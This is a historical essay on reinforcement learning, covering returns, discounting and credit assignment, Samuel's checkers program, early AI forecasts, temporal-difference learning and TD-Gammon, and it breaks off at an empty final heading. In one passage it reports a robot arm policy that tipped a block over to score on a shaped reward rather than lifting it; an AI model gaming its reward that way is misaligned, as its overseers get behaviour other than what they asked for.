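# Reinforcement learning's record against early optimistic predictions

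## What reinforcement learning is and what makes long tasks hard for it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and, more recently, language models. Several times since the 1950s, a striking result has raised hopes of fast and general progress, but years have then passed before anyone got the same methods to work on harder or longer tasks. Judging those hopes, and what they imply for today's forecasts, requires knowing why long tasks are difficult for RL.

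### The loop of action and reward

An RL system learns much as a driver in a new city learns the way to work. At each junction, the driver looks at the traffic (an observation) and takes a turn (an action), which leads to another junction and another choice. If each minute on the road counts as a reward of −1, the fastest drive has the highest total reward. Over some weeks, the driver tries different turns, drops those that led to slow mornings and keeps the rest. In an RL system, a program (the agent) takes the place of the driver, and the agent's surroundings (the environment) take the place of the streets.

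The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. The driver's policy specifies which way to turn at every junction in every state of the traffic. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, which for the driver is the negative of the number of minutes left to drive. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation, much as the driver knows at a certain bridge that work is about fifteen minutes away. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) formally define the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected return in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In deep RL, a deep neural network represents the policy or the value function.

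Much of machine learning works from labelled examples instead. A trainer supplies the right answer for each case, and the system adjusts itself to reduce its error. The driver would learn this way if a passenger who knew the city named the correct turn at every junction. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective by one of the field's founders, distinguishes the two approaches by their feedback. An error measures how far the system's action was from the correct one, whereas a reward only evaluates the action, and whoever gives the reward need not know the correct action. Barto compares this to a film critic who can dislike a film without any concrete idea of how to improve it.

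This makes RL usable where nobody can write down the right answers, but a single number carries much less information than a right answer, and Barto grants that RL systems learn slowly by comparison. Researchers therefore pay attention to sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained simulated two-legged robots to run with simulated experience equivalent to one or two weeks of real time. In games, an agent can easily gather experience by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play.

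### How far ahead an agent looks

A plain sum of rewards causes trouble when a task has no natural end, because the sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted return from time t as

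$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where R with a subscript is the reward at that step. With γ near 0 the agent is short-sighted. With γ near 1 it gives distant rewards almost their full weight, and the return stays finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards themselves are bounded.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting. Practitioners call this number the effective horizon and treat it as how far ahead an agent looks. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000. According to Schulman and colleagues, discounting amounts to dropping the effects of an action that arrive much later than this horizon.

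The rule is rough. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. A stricter definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the total weight, which comes to 299 steps for all but 5% and 459 for all but 1%. A reward 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one. The simple rule also has some empirical use. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) modelled how many training updates a network needed before it moved from one policy to another. A linear function of 1/(1−γ) and one other setting fitted the results closely, with each extra step of effective horizon adding about 15 updates, though the experiment covered only γ between 0.97 and 0.99.

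These horizons are in steps, and a step can be any length of time. With γ at 0.99, an agent that sends ten commands a second to a robot's motors has a horizon of ten seconds, while one that makes one decision a day has a horizon of more than three months. It is hard to compare claims about "long" tasks without knowing how long a step is.

Setting γ very close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight, but it also makes returns vary more, which makes learning harder. The same action in the same situation can lead to different returns because the future is partly random, and this variation grows when rewards are summed over a long stretch. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a common way to reduce the variation, but one that biases the objective, so the agent optimises something slightly different from the real task. Schulman and colleagues regard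 bias as more harmful than variation, since more data averages out noise but leaves bias in place.

### Three separate difficulties

To learn a long task, a learner has to succeed at least once, work out which actions led to that success, and then repeat them without error. Each step gets harder as the task gets longer, but at very different rates. The table shows the calculations for simple invented tasks, and the following paragraphs explain the assumptions.

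| Steps in the task | Odds of success when choosing at random between two options per step | Runs needed to detect the effect of one choice | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 40 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 80 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | about 400 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | about 4,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

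#### Exploration

Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find reward. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the agent receives a reward only if all 20 are right. This is a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely and often only when the whole task is done. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million tries. Until it succeeds, every try earns zero reward, so it has nothing to learn from. At one choice per second, a million tries take about eight months. With 30 choices, the expected wait is about a thousand years.

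One way to make such tasks easier is to reward partial progress. If the agent received a point for each correct choice, and could carry on after a wrong one, a single pass would reveal all 20 answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a researcher who had worked at Google Brain, calls these shaped rewards and says they are often much easier to learn from. They can also teach the wrong behavior. In one of Irpan's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to lift a block and stack it on another, so they rewarded the height of the block's bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. As of 2018, Irpan knew of no general-purpose exploration method, such as rewarding an agent for novelty, that worked consistently across environments.

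The odds also depend on the agent's initial policy. If it already makes each choice correctly nine times in ten, the agent completes all 20 in about 12% of tries. Exploration is then hardly an obstacle, even though the task is just as long. Prior knowledge can therefore matter more than the learning algorithm, at least for this difficulty.

#### Credit assignment

Once a reward arrives, the agent must work out which earlier actions caused it. Marvin Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small task in which the first action alone decides whether the agent succeeds. If such a task had 100 actions, the obvious ways of sharing out the reward would give the first action too little credit. Equal shares would give it 1%. Shares that shrink with the delay before the reward, at a γ of 0.99, would give it 37% of what the last action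 gets, even though the last action is irrelevant.

With enough runs, an agent can learn which choices helped by comparing results, but the number of runs it needs grows with the length of the task. Suppose the score is the number of correct choices out of 100, and the agent makes every choice at random. Getting one particular choice right adds 1 to the score, while the other 99 make the score vary with a standard deviation of about 5. Detecting the effect of that one choice at two standard errors takes about 400 runs, or about 4,000 if the task has 1,000 choices. Schulman and colleagues make the general point that estimates of how to improve a policy become noisier as the horizon grows, because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of earlier and later actions.

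Value functions help by estimating future reward, which lets the agent judge an action before the delayed reward arrives. A driver who knows that one junction is normally fifteen minutes from work and another twenty-five can tell at once that a turn from the first to the second was bad. But the agent has to learn these estimates too, and wrong estimates introduce their own bias.

#### Reliability

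Exploration and credit assignment are problems of training, whereas reliability remains a problem after training has succeeded. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step it does so in about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this relation around. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps that an agent can complete with success rate s is approximately

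$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

For even odds of success this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An employer who insists on 80% success can trust the less accurate agent with only about 22 steps. (The 50% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, also uses even odds but expresses the length of tasks in the time a skilled human needs.)

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that any single error makes the task fail. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on language models with a deliberately easy exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first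 turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept it above 50% until turn 69.

The models' own mistakes were partly responsible. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Larger models could handle longer tasks but still had this weakness. Models that reason at length before answering did not show it, and a reasoning version of GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on long puzzles falls quickly even when each step is simple, and that larger models do better on single steps but still accumulate errors. Sinha and colleagues put more emphasis on the gains from scale. The two positions are compatible, since greater accuracy on each step lets models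 complete longer tasks but does not remove the limit on length.

The second assumption, by contrast, makes the formula too pessimistic for tasks where errors can be repaired. A driver who misses a turn can go back and loses only minutes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The formula is still too optimistic for tasks where one error makes the next more likely.

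### Predictions, stalls and the evidence for them

An optimistic prediction here means a public statement by a named person or organisation that learning agents would soon manage a harder or more general task than those they had already mastered. A prediction needs a date to be scored, because otherwise nobody can say exactly when it failed, but undated predictions still show what people expected.

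A stall is a period of years in which nobody extended a celebrated result to the harder tasks that people had expected it to make possible. A field can stall while making good progress elsewhere, because the comparison is with what people had expected. A stall can happen because researchers tried and failed or because they moved on to other problems, and only the failed attempts are direct evidence about the method.

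Four kinds of record are relevant to these questions. One is dated predictions, which are especially useful because nobody can change them afterwards. But their wording can be vague ("human-level" can mean many things), and the ones people remember are a biased sample, because people tend to repeat the spectacular misses and forget forecasts that were roughly right.

Benchmark series, meaning scores on the same test over several years, are more systematic, but Irpan observes that deep RL researchers commonly train and test an agent in the same environment. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the agent performs elsewhere. Scores can also understate progress. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point, but by the formula above it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

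Replication studies, in which researchers rerun a published method, come closest to a direct check, but a failure to replicate is hard to interpret. Irpan ran one algorithm ten times on a simple pendulum task, changing only the random starting numbers, and three of the runs failed. A poor result may therefore come from a programming error, badly chosen settings or bad luck. Randomness can also make a method look better than it is, since one that works only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

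Participants' recollections include what papers leave out, such as why people took up or dropped a line of work. Barto draws on 40 years of experience and describes which findings surprised him. But he wrote in 2019, when RL had become prominent, and hindsight can change how people remember their expectations. People who stayed in a field are also more likely to write its history than those who gave up.

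Unpublished failures affect all four kinds of record. Irpan notes that researchers run into negative results most often, but that positive results are easier to turn into a story. The published record therefore probably makes RL look more dependable than it was at the time. Someone who writes a history by looking for disappointments will have the opposite bias, and will tend to overlook results that quietly spread to new tasks.

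## 1948 to 1987: early learning machines and the turn away from trial and error

The idea of a machine that learns from reward is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report that Barto quotes, Alan Turing described a machine that would learn from signals of pleasure and pain. When it had no rule for a situation, it would choose an action at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would erase all provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little to develop the design.

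Others built working devices in the early 1950s. Claude Shannon made an electromechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze. Marvin Minsky built a maze-learning machine that histories of AI usually date to 1951, and in his 1954 dissertation he described an analogue neural network that learned from reward. Also in 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated such a network on a digital computer. These were small demonstrations, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than Samuel himself could.

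### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned by 1955. He explained the method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program judged a board position with a formula that he called a scoring polynomial:

$$\text{score} = P + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}$$

P stands for the program's advantage in pieces. Each x measures another feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight the program learned. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and it regularly replaced the least useful ones. In today's terms, the polynomial is a value function.

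The program chose a move by looking ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, usually at least three moves deep and further when captures were pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions scored +8 and −5, and after the second, between +3 and +2. The opponent would pick −5 after the first move and +2 after the second, so the program plays the second move, and +2 becomes the backed-up score of the current position.

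The program also used the backed-up score to learn, by comparing it with the score that the polynomial had given its position one move earlier. If the backed-up score was +2 and the earlier score was −1, the difference (Samuel's "delta") was +3, which suggests that the polynomial had undervalued the position. The program then shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favor and away from those that had counted against it. It did this indirectly, by tracking how often the sign of each term agreed with the sign of delta.

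A score that takes several further moves into account is usually more reliable than one that does not, so the program could correct itself without waiting for the end of the game. In Samuel's first series of 28 games, about 20 moves per game led to a change in the polynomial, or about 560 corrections in all, compared with the 28 results that wins and losses alone would have supplied. Samuel noticed that a formula could be useless and still pass this test. For example, one that counted the squares on the board would always match its own later scores. He prevented this by fixing the weight of the piece advantage himself, so the program learned to get ahead in pieces, which is a good but imperfect stand-in for winning.

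Much of the training was self-play between two versions of the program. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and received Alpha's when Alpha did well. Over the first 28 games, play improved from extremely poor to what observers called better than average, but the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. After several repairs, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against comparing the two series closely, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating during part of the second series.

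He wrote that learning schemes could now greatly outperform an average person and might eventually pay for themselves on real-life problems, but he gave no date. He also pointed out that his approach needed new programming for every new task, and that general-purpose learning networks were a long way from practical use.

### The 1962 game and its publicity

The publicity for Samuel's checkers program was less modest. The program appeared on television in February 1956. According to a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, IBM's president predicted that showing it to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and it did. Schaeffer led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces his account.

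In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, in a single game. Samuel had arranged the contest because the editors of an AI anthology wanted to print the program's best game. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won that event. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, a recent company history, calls him a "self-described" master.

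The moves survive, so anyone can check the quality of play. According to Chinook's analysis in the 1990s, the game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king on his 16th move. The program later made a serious mistake, on a move praised as a masterstroke in Samuel's published notes, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Schaeffer had an interest in showing that checkers was still an open problem, but the computer analysis does not depend on his opinion.

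Nealey won a postal rematch, organised the following year, with one win and five draws. The program then played the world's best players, but accounts of the results differ. Schaeffer writes that in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing each other for the world championship. Samuel's second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), mentions a 1965 match in which Hellman won four games by post and drew one hurried game at the board. These may be separate matches or two versions of the same one. Neither account records a win for the program against a top player, and Samuel wrote that it could not outplay masters.

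Many people nevertheless believed that computers had solved checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that the game would be completely decidable within ten years, but it was still unsolved in the mid-1990s. Magazine writers in the late 1970s called checkers programs unbeatable, and Schaeffer recalls that in 1992 an official of a Canadian funding agency explained a rejected grant by asking whether Samuel had already solved the game thirty years earlier. Researchers had moved on to chess. Exaggerating a success can therefore hold back research, just as a failure can. When Chinook took the world title in 1994, its developers had set the weights in its scoring formula by hand because automatic tuning gave worse results.

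### Credit assignment as a practical limit

All such learners face the credit assignment problem, which Minsky named in 1961. Turing's design handled it crudely, since one pain signal would erase the good choices along with the bad. Samuel's backed-up scores worked better because they passed information from later positions back to earlier ones, but they solved the problem only in part.

Samuel had already run into the problem of assigning credit in his own tests. His program ignored small differences between scores to keep learning stable, so it credited positions that allowed a spectacular move but not the quieter positions that led up to it. To correct this, Samuel compared scores over a longer stretch of play, until the difference was large enough to matter, though he saw that this could credit positions too far back in the game.

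The program also had to credit the right parts of the formula. When a score proved too low, any of 16 terms might have been responsible. In a draft epilogue to his two papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel wrote that the program had credited or debited all of them more or less indiscriminately, and he attributed its improvement to brute speed. Assigning credit also could not make up for a concept missing from his list of features. In 1967 he reported that he had made no progress in getting the program to invent new features, and that the original method had soon reached a plateau because of the list's limits.

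The program had even more trouble learning when the consequences of a move were delayed. After 28 games it had still not learned to win one standard ending, with two kings against one. Samuel concluded that adjusting weights worked best when consequences came soon, and that memorising positions and their scores helped more when they came late. But a program that had memorised about 53,000 positions still played a poor middle game, and he estimated that a significant improvement would take at least 20 times as many. This is an early measurement of RL's difficulty with long tasks, although the slow computers of the time also contributed.

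### How widespread the optimism was

The best-known predictions about AI were made during the years of Samuel's work. Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

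These predictions were about AI in general, so they are weak evidence that anyone oversold RL. Chess, for instance, was hardly a test of RL. Samuel remarked in his epilogue that the better chess programs relied almost entirely on speed and used no machine learning. Minsky's 1967 passage comes closest to RL, listing machines that learn to play games among the beginnings of the coming revolution. Bellman's forecast was about Samuel's game, but it concerned calculating perfect play, which does not require a program that learns.

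Even for AI as a whole, the optimism was less uniform than its reputation suggests. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of the predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but finds that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, people often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but leave out that he expected humans to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. A notorious 1970 magazine quotation has Minsky promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but the article is full of errors and Minsky denied having said it.

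Some prominent figures were sceptical. Shannon said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce of Bell Labs remained unconvinced after hearing Minsky and John McCarthy make the optimists' case at a 1961 panel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique in 1965. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

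Most early AI papers gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason than enthusiasts to publish their expectations. If so, the surviving forecasts overstate how hopeful the field was. He admits that his review is weakened by his having read the sceptics knowing they had been right about the pace of progress.

### Why researchers turned away from trial and error

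If few people promised much for RL, something other than disappointment must explain its neglect after about 1960. Barto offers an explanation from his own experience. In the late 1970s he joined a University of Massachusetts project that surveyed the early history of learning machines, and he was surprised to find that genuine trial and error had largely disappeared from it.

One reason, he argues, was that researchers believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying error correction, in which a teacher supplies the right answer. Farley and Clark started with reward but hoped to build systems that could classify patterns, and their second paper dealt only with classification. The best-known neural networks of the next few years, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron and Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's ADALINE, also learned from right answers. Widrow and Hoff even compared their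 method to a boss seeking a better worker "by trial and error".

The other reason was a change of fashion, as most AI researchers turned away from learning of any kind and toward symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and facts. They regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method", one that uses little knowledge of the problem.

Barto spent his career on RL and may see the field's neglect as more of a mistake than it was. But Samuel's papers, which he wrote for other purposes, show the same drift in his own career. Samuel found that the program learned much faster when it adjusted its weights to match masters' moves in published games, which is learning from right answers. He also replaced the polynomial with tables that could capture how features interact. In 1967 he had high hopes for these changes, but according to the epilogue, even players below master strength soon learned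 to lead the program into positions it handled very badly. By then he thought researchers should question masters and write their knowledge into the program, much as the symbolic school would have advised.

Samuel worked on one game for years and failed to reach master level, which is evidence against his methods on the computers he had. Most other researchers in these decades never tried RL, so their lack of results is not evidence about what it could have done.

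### Pole balancing and the revival

A few people kept working on trial and error. Mathematicians studied simple reward-driven learners from the early 1960s, mostly outside AI. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It divided the possible states of the cart and pole into "boxes" and learned whether to push left or right in each one. In 1973 Widrow and two colleagues returned to the subject with what they called "learning with a critic", but Barto describes this as an isolated attempt.

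The revival began in 1972, when A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, proposed that each neuron is a hedonist, which adjusts its connections to get more of a local form of pleasure and less pain. The purpose of Barto's project was to find out whether this idea was new and worth pursuing. Barto and his student Richard Sutton concluded that it was both, since AI had mostly neglected this kind of learning.

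In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the pole-balancing task of BOXES. The only reward signal was a penalty when the pole fell, which might come long after the push that caused the fall. They split the learner into an actor, which chose the pushes, and a critic, which learned to predict the penalty. If a push made the predicted penalty worse, the actor received a negative signal immediately. The critic learned in much the same way as Samuel's scoring polynomial, by moving each prediction towards a later one, and Sutton developed this method into temporal-difference learning.

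Barto was surprised that his student had improved on a central part of such a famous program. He was more surprised that both methods were closely related to dynamic programming, a technique that Bellman had introduced in the 1950s for choosing the best sequence of decisions. Barto found no sign that Samuel and Bellman had known of each other's work. He suggests that checkers was far from Bellman's interests, although Bellman's 1965 forecast shows that he did think about the game. Outside AI, Paul Werbos had recognised the connections between dynamic programming, prediction and learning by 1977, but AI researchers had long dismissed dynamic programming as little more than a simple form of search.

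## 1988 to 2012: TD-Gammon and the attempts to repeat it

Sutton set out the general form of temporal-difference (TD) learning in 1988. For a few years, researchers tried it only on small tasks such as pole balancing. Then Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the world's best players. Others tried similar methods on chess, Go and practical problems, mostly with weaker results. By 1998, researchers were arguing in print about how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the method and how much from the game.

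### How temporal-difference learning works

TD learning trains a value function by moving each estimate towards a later one. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table with one estimate, V(s), for every situation s. When an action takes it from s to a new situation s′ and earns a reward r, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The part in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one made a step later. The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves.

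Suppose a driver believes that a junction is 15 minutes from work. Five minutes after passing it, the driver reaches a second junction that is usually 14 minutes from work, so 19 minutes would have been a better estimate for the first. With α at 0.1, the driver can raise the first estimate from 15 to 15.4 minutes before arriving. Over many mornings, the effect of roadworks near the office spreads back through the estimates, one junction at a time.

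This spread is slow on a long route. Sutton's TD(λ) speeds it up by correcting earlier estimates as well. For a neural network with weights w, the change after each step is

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Y with a subscript is the network's estimate at that step, and the gradient ∇ measures how a small change in each weight would alter it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction for older positions. At λ = 0.7, the position three steps back gets 34% of the full correction and the one ten steps back gets 3%. If the only reward is the game's result, that result replaces the next estimate at the last step. Samuel's checkers program had also learned from later scores, but it adjusted its weights by a cruder rule.

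### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board, and either can send a lone opposing checker back to the start. The game has roughly 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store a value for each in a table. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program cannot search many moves ahead as chess programs do and has to judge positions well instead.

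In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro trained a network to judge backgammon positions. Its 198 inputs described where the checkers stood, with no hints about strategy. Up to 40 hidden units between the inputs and outputs let a network represent more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Four outputs estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a "gammon", a win that counts double. The program scored the position each legal move would produce and chose the move with the best score for the side to play. It played both sides, and TD(λ) adjusted the network's weights.

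The network began with random weights and played at random, so its early games could last hundreds or thousands of steps instead of the usual 50 to 60. Tesauro expected nothing useful from training on the whole game and tried it only as a reference point for more sensible approaches. But after 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, the largest network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. Untrained networks won about 1%. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% against Gammontool and an expert about 75%.

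Tesauro also trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move. The best of these won only 59.4% of its games against Gammontool. It lost to the self-taught network, which had learned from reward rather than expert moves, by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games.

Tesauro had feared that training time might grow exponentially with the length of the game, but it did not in his tests. Endgames of about 14 steps, races of about 20 and full games of 50 to 60 all took tens of thousands of training games or somewhat more. The network played the early part of the game well and the final race poorly, even though early moves are further from the result it learns from. He concluded that the way a network represents positions mattered more than their distance from the end of the game. This is evidence that RL can cope with longer tasks, though only up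 to about 60 steps and in a game with other helpful properties.

The network could also choose good moves with inaccurate estimates. Its estimates of the chance of winning were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move is often better than the next best by 1 point or less. But the positions reachable from a given roll are very similar, so the estimates for them tended to be off by the same amount, and the errors cancelled out when the network compared them.

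### Results against people

The self-taught network was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won a computer tournament in 1989. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by giving the network Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which described features such as the strength of a blockade. Later versions also looked one move further ahead, at the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

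| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without expert features | 200,000 | Neurogammon | 50% of 10,000 games |
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | several top players | lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost by 1 point over 40 games |

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports the match results. *TD Gammon*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives the training figures for the numbered versions and lists 80 hidden units for versions 1.0 and 2.1. Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel were former world champions, and Malcolm Davis was the 11th-highest rated player in the world.

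These matches are too short to measure small differences in skill. Even if every game were worth a single point, luck alone would typically shift the total over 40 games by about six points either way. Analysts therefore also used rollouts, in which a computer plays the game out thousands of times after each candidate move, with different dice. *TD Gammon* reports that, by this measure, version 2.1 lost 0.163 points per game through poor moves in the Robertie match, compared with 0.188 for Robertie. The program also made smaller errors than Robertie in deciding when to double the stakes, though it did this with a 1970s formula that Tesauro had added, not a skill learned from self-play.

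Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, told Tesauro that TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own. The program also changed how people played. For some 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by exposing a checker to take a useful point quickly. After TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a different move, some leading players tried it, and within a few years the old move had almost vanished from tournaments.

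TD-Gammon taught itself to play at an intermediate level from nothing, which is partly why it is famous. To reach master level, it also needed human-designed features, search and more training.

### Chess and Go

Tesauro called TD learning a promising general-purpose technique and suggested robot control and financial trading as applications. But he explained why other tasks might be harder. The value of a chess piece depends heavily on where the other pieces are, so the simple rules that a backgammon network learns first would be less useful. Chess also has no dice to vary the training games. In financial trading, a learner might have only a fixed amount of historical data, whereas simulated games can provide as much data as computing power allows.

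He reported encouraging early results from other researchers. In Othello, a self-taught network convincingly beat a conventional program of intermediate to advanced strength. In chess, Sebastian Thrun was training a program, later known as NeuroChess, on games against the freely available GNU Chess. NeuroChess improved but still lost most of these games.

KnightCap, a chess program that Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver described in 1998, did better. It combined deep search with hand-built features, whose weights it adjusted with a form of TD learning. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from about 1650 to about 2150 in roughly 300 games, which took it from an average club player to a strong amateur. But it started with sensible values for the pieces and learned from games against people and other programs rather than from self-play alone. It was also far weaker than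 the best chess computers. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997 with search and a largely hand-designed evaluation function.

Go was even harder. A close copy of Tesauro's set-up on a 9×9 board needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public-domain program. Networks designed around the structure of the Go board learned more efficiently, but no TD learner of the 1990s came near professional play on the full 19×19 board.

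These were real attempts on harder games, so they are evidence about the method and not just about researchers' priorities. But they ran on the computers of the time. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer, told Communications of the ACM in 2016 that computers in TD-Gammon's day were 10,000 times slower for the same money, which ruled out very deep networks.

### Did backgammon do the work?

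Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that the game deserved much of the credit. They tested this by replacing TD learning with one of the simplest methods available, known as hill-climbing. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. The procedure was as follows:

1. Add small random changes to the weights of the current champion to make a challenger.
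2. Play a few games between the two, in pairs with the same dice, so that luck matters less.
3. If the challenger wins at least three of four games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

Later challengers had to win five games out of six, and eventually seven out of eight. The method never identified which move had won a game, yet after 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. When they repeated the run ten times with the original schedule for raising the win requirement, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive when they raised the requirement only after challengers had begun to win often enough.

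They argued that backgammon avoids the usual problems of learning by self-play. In chess, a program playing itself can settle into a narrow style or easy draws that never expose its weaknesses. In backgammon, the dice keep producing new positions, draws are impossible, and an early mistake rarely decides the game. When their champion played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while opposing checkers were still in contact. Almost every move could therefore affect the result and give the program something to learn from.

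Tesauro replied in the same journal with *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998), disputing the claim that hill-climbing had reached a similar level to his 1992 networks. He played those networks against Pubeval for the first time, and the one with 20 hidden units won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the gap between the hill-climbing player and his networks at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

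He also offered an explanation, based on his own rerun of the hill-climbing experiment. His best network won 41% of its games, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. A network with such small weights behaves almost like a plain weighted sum, so its hidden units add little. The network had apparently learned that some features are good and others bad, but not how their value depends on the rest of the board.

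Both sides were partly right. A learner with no credit assignment within a game went from winning almost no games against Pubeval to winning 40%, which is strong evidence that backgammon itself helped. Three years earlier, Tesauro had listed the dice among the reasons for his success. But TD learning clearly learned more from the same games. The experiment also provides little evidence about the final step to master level, because Pollack and Blair did not add expert features or search to their player.

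### When value estimates run away

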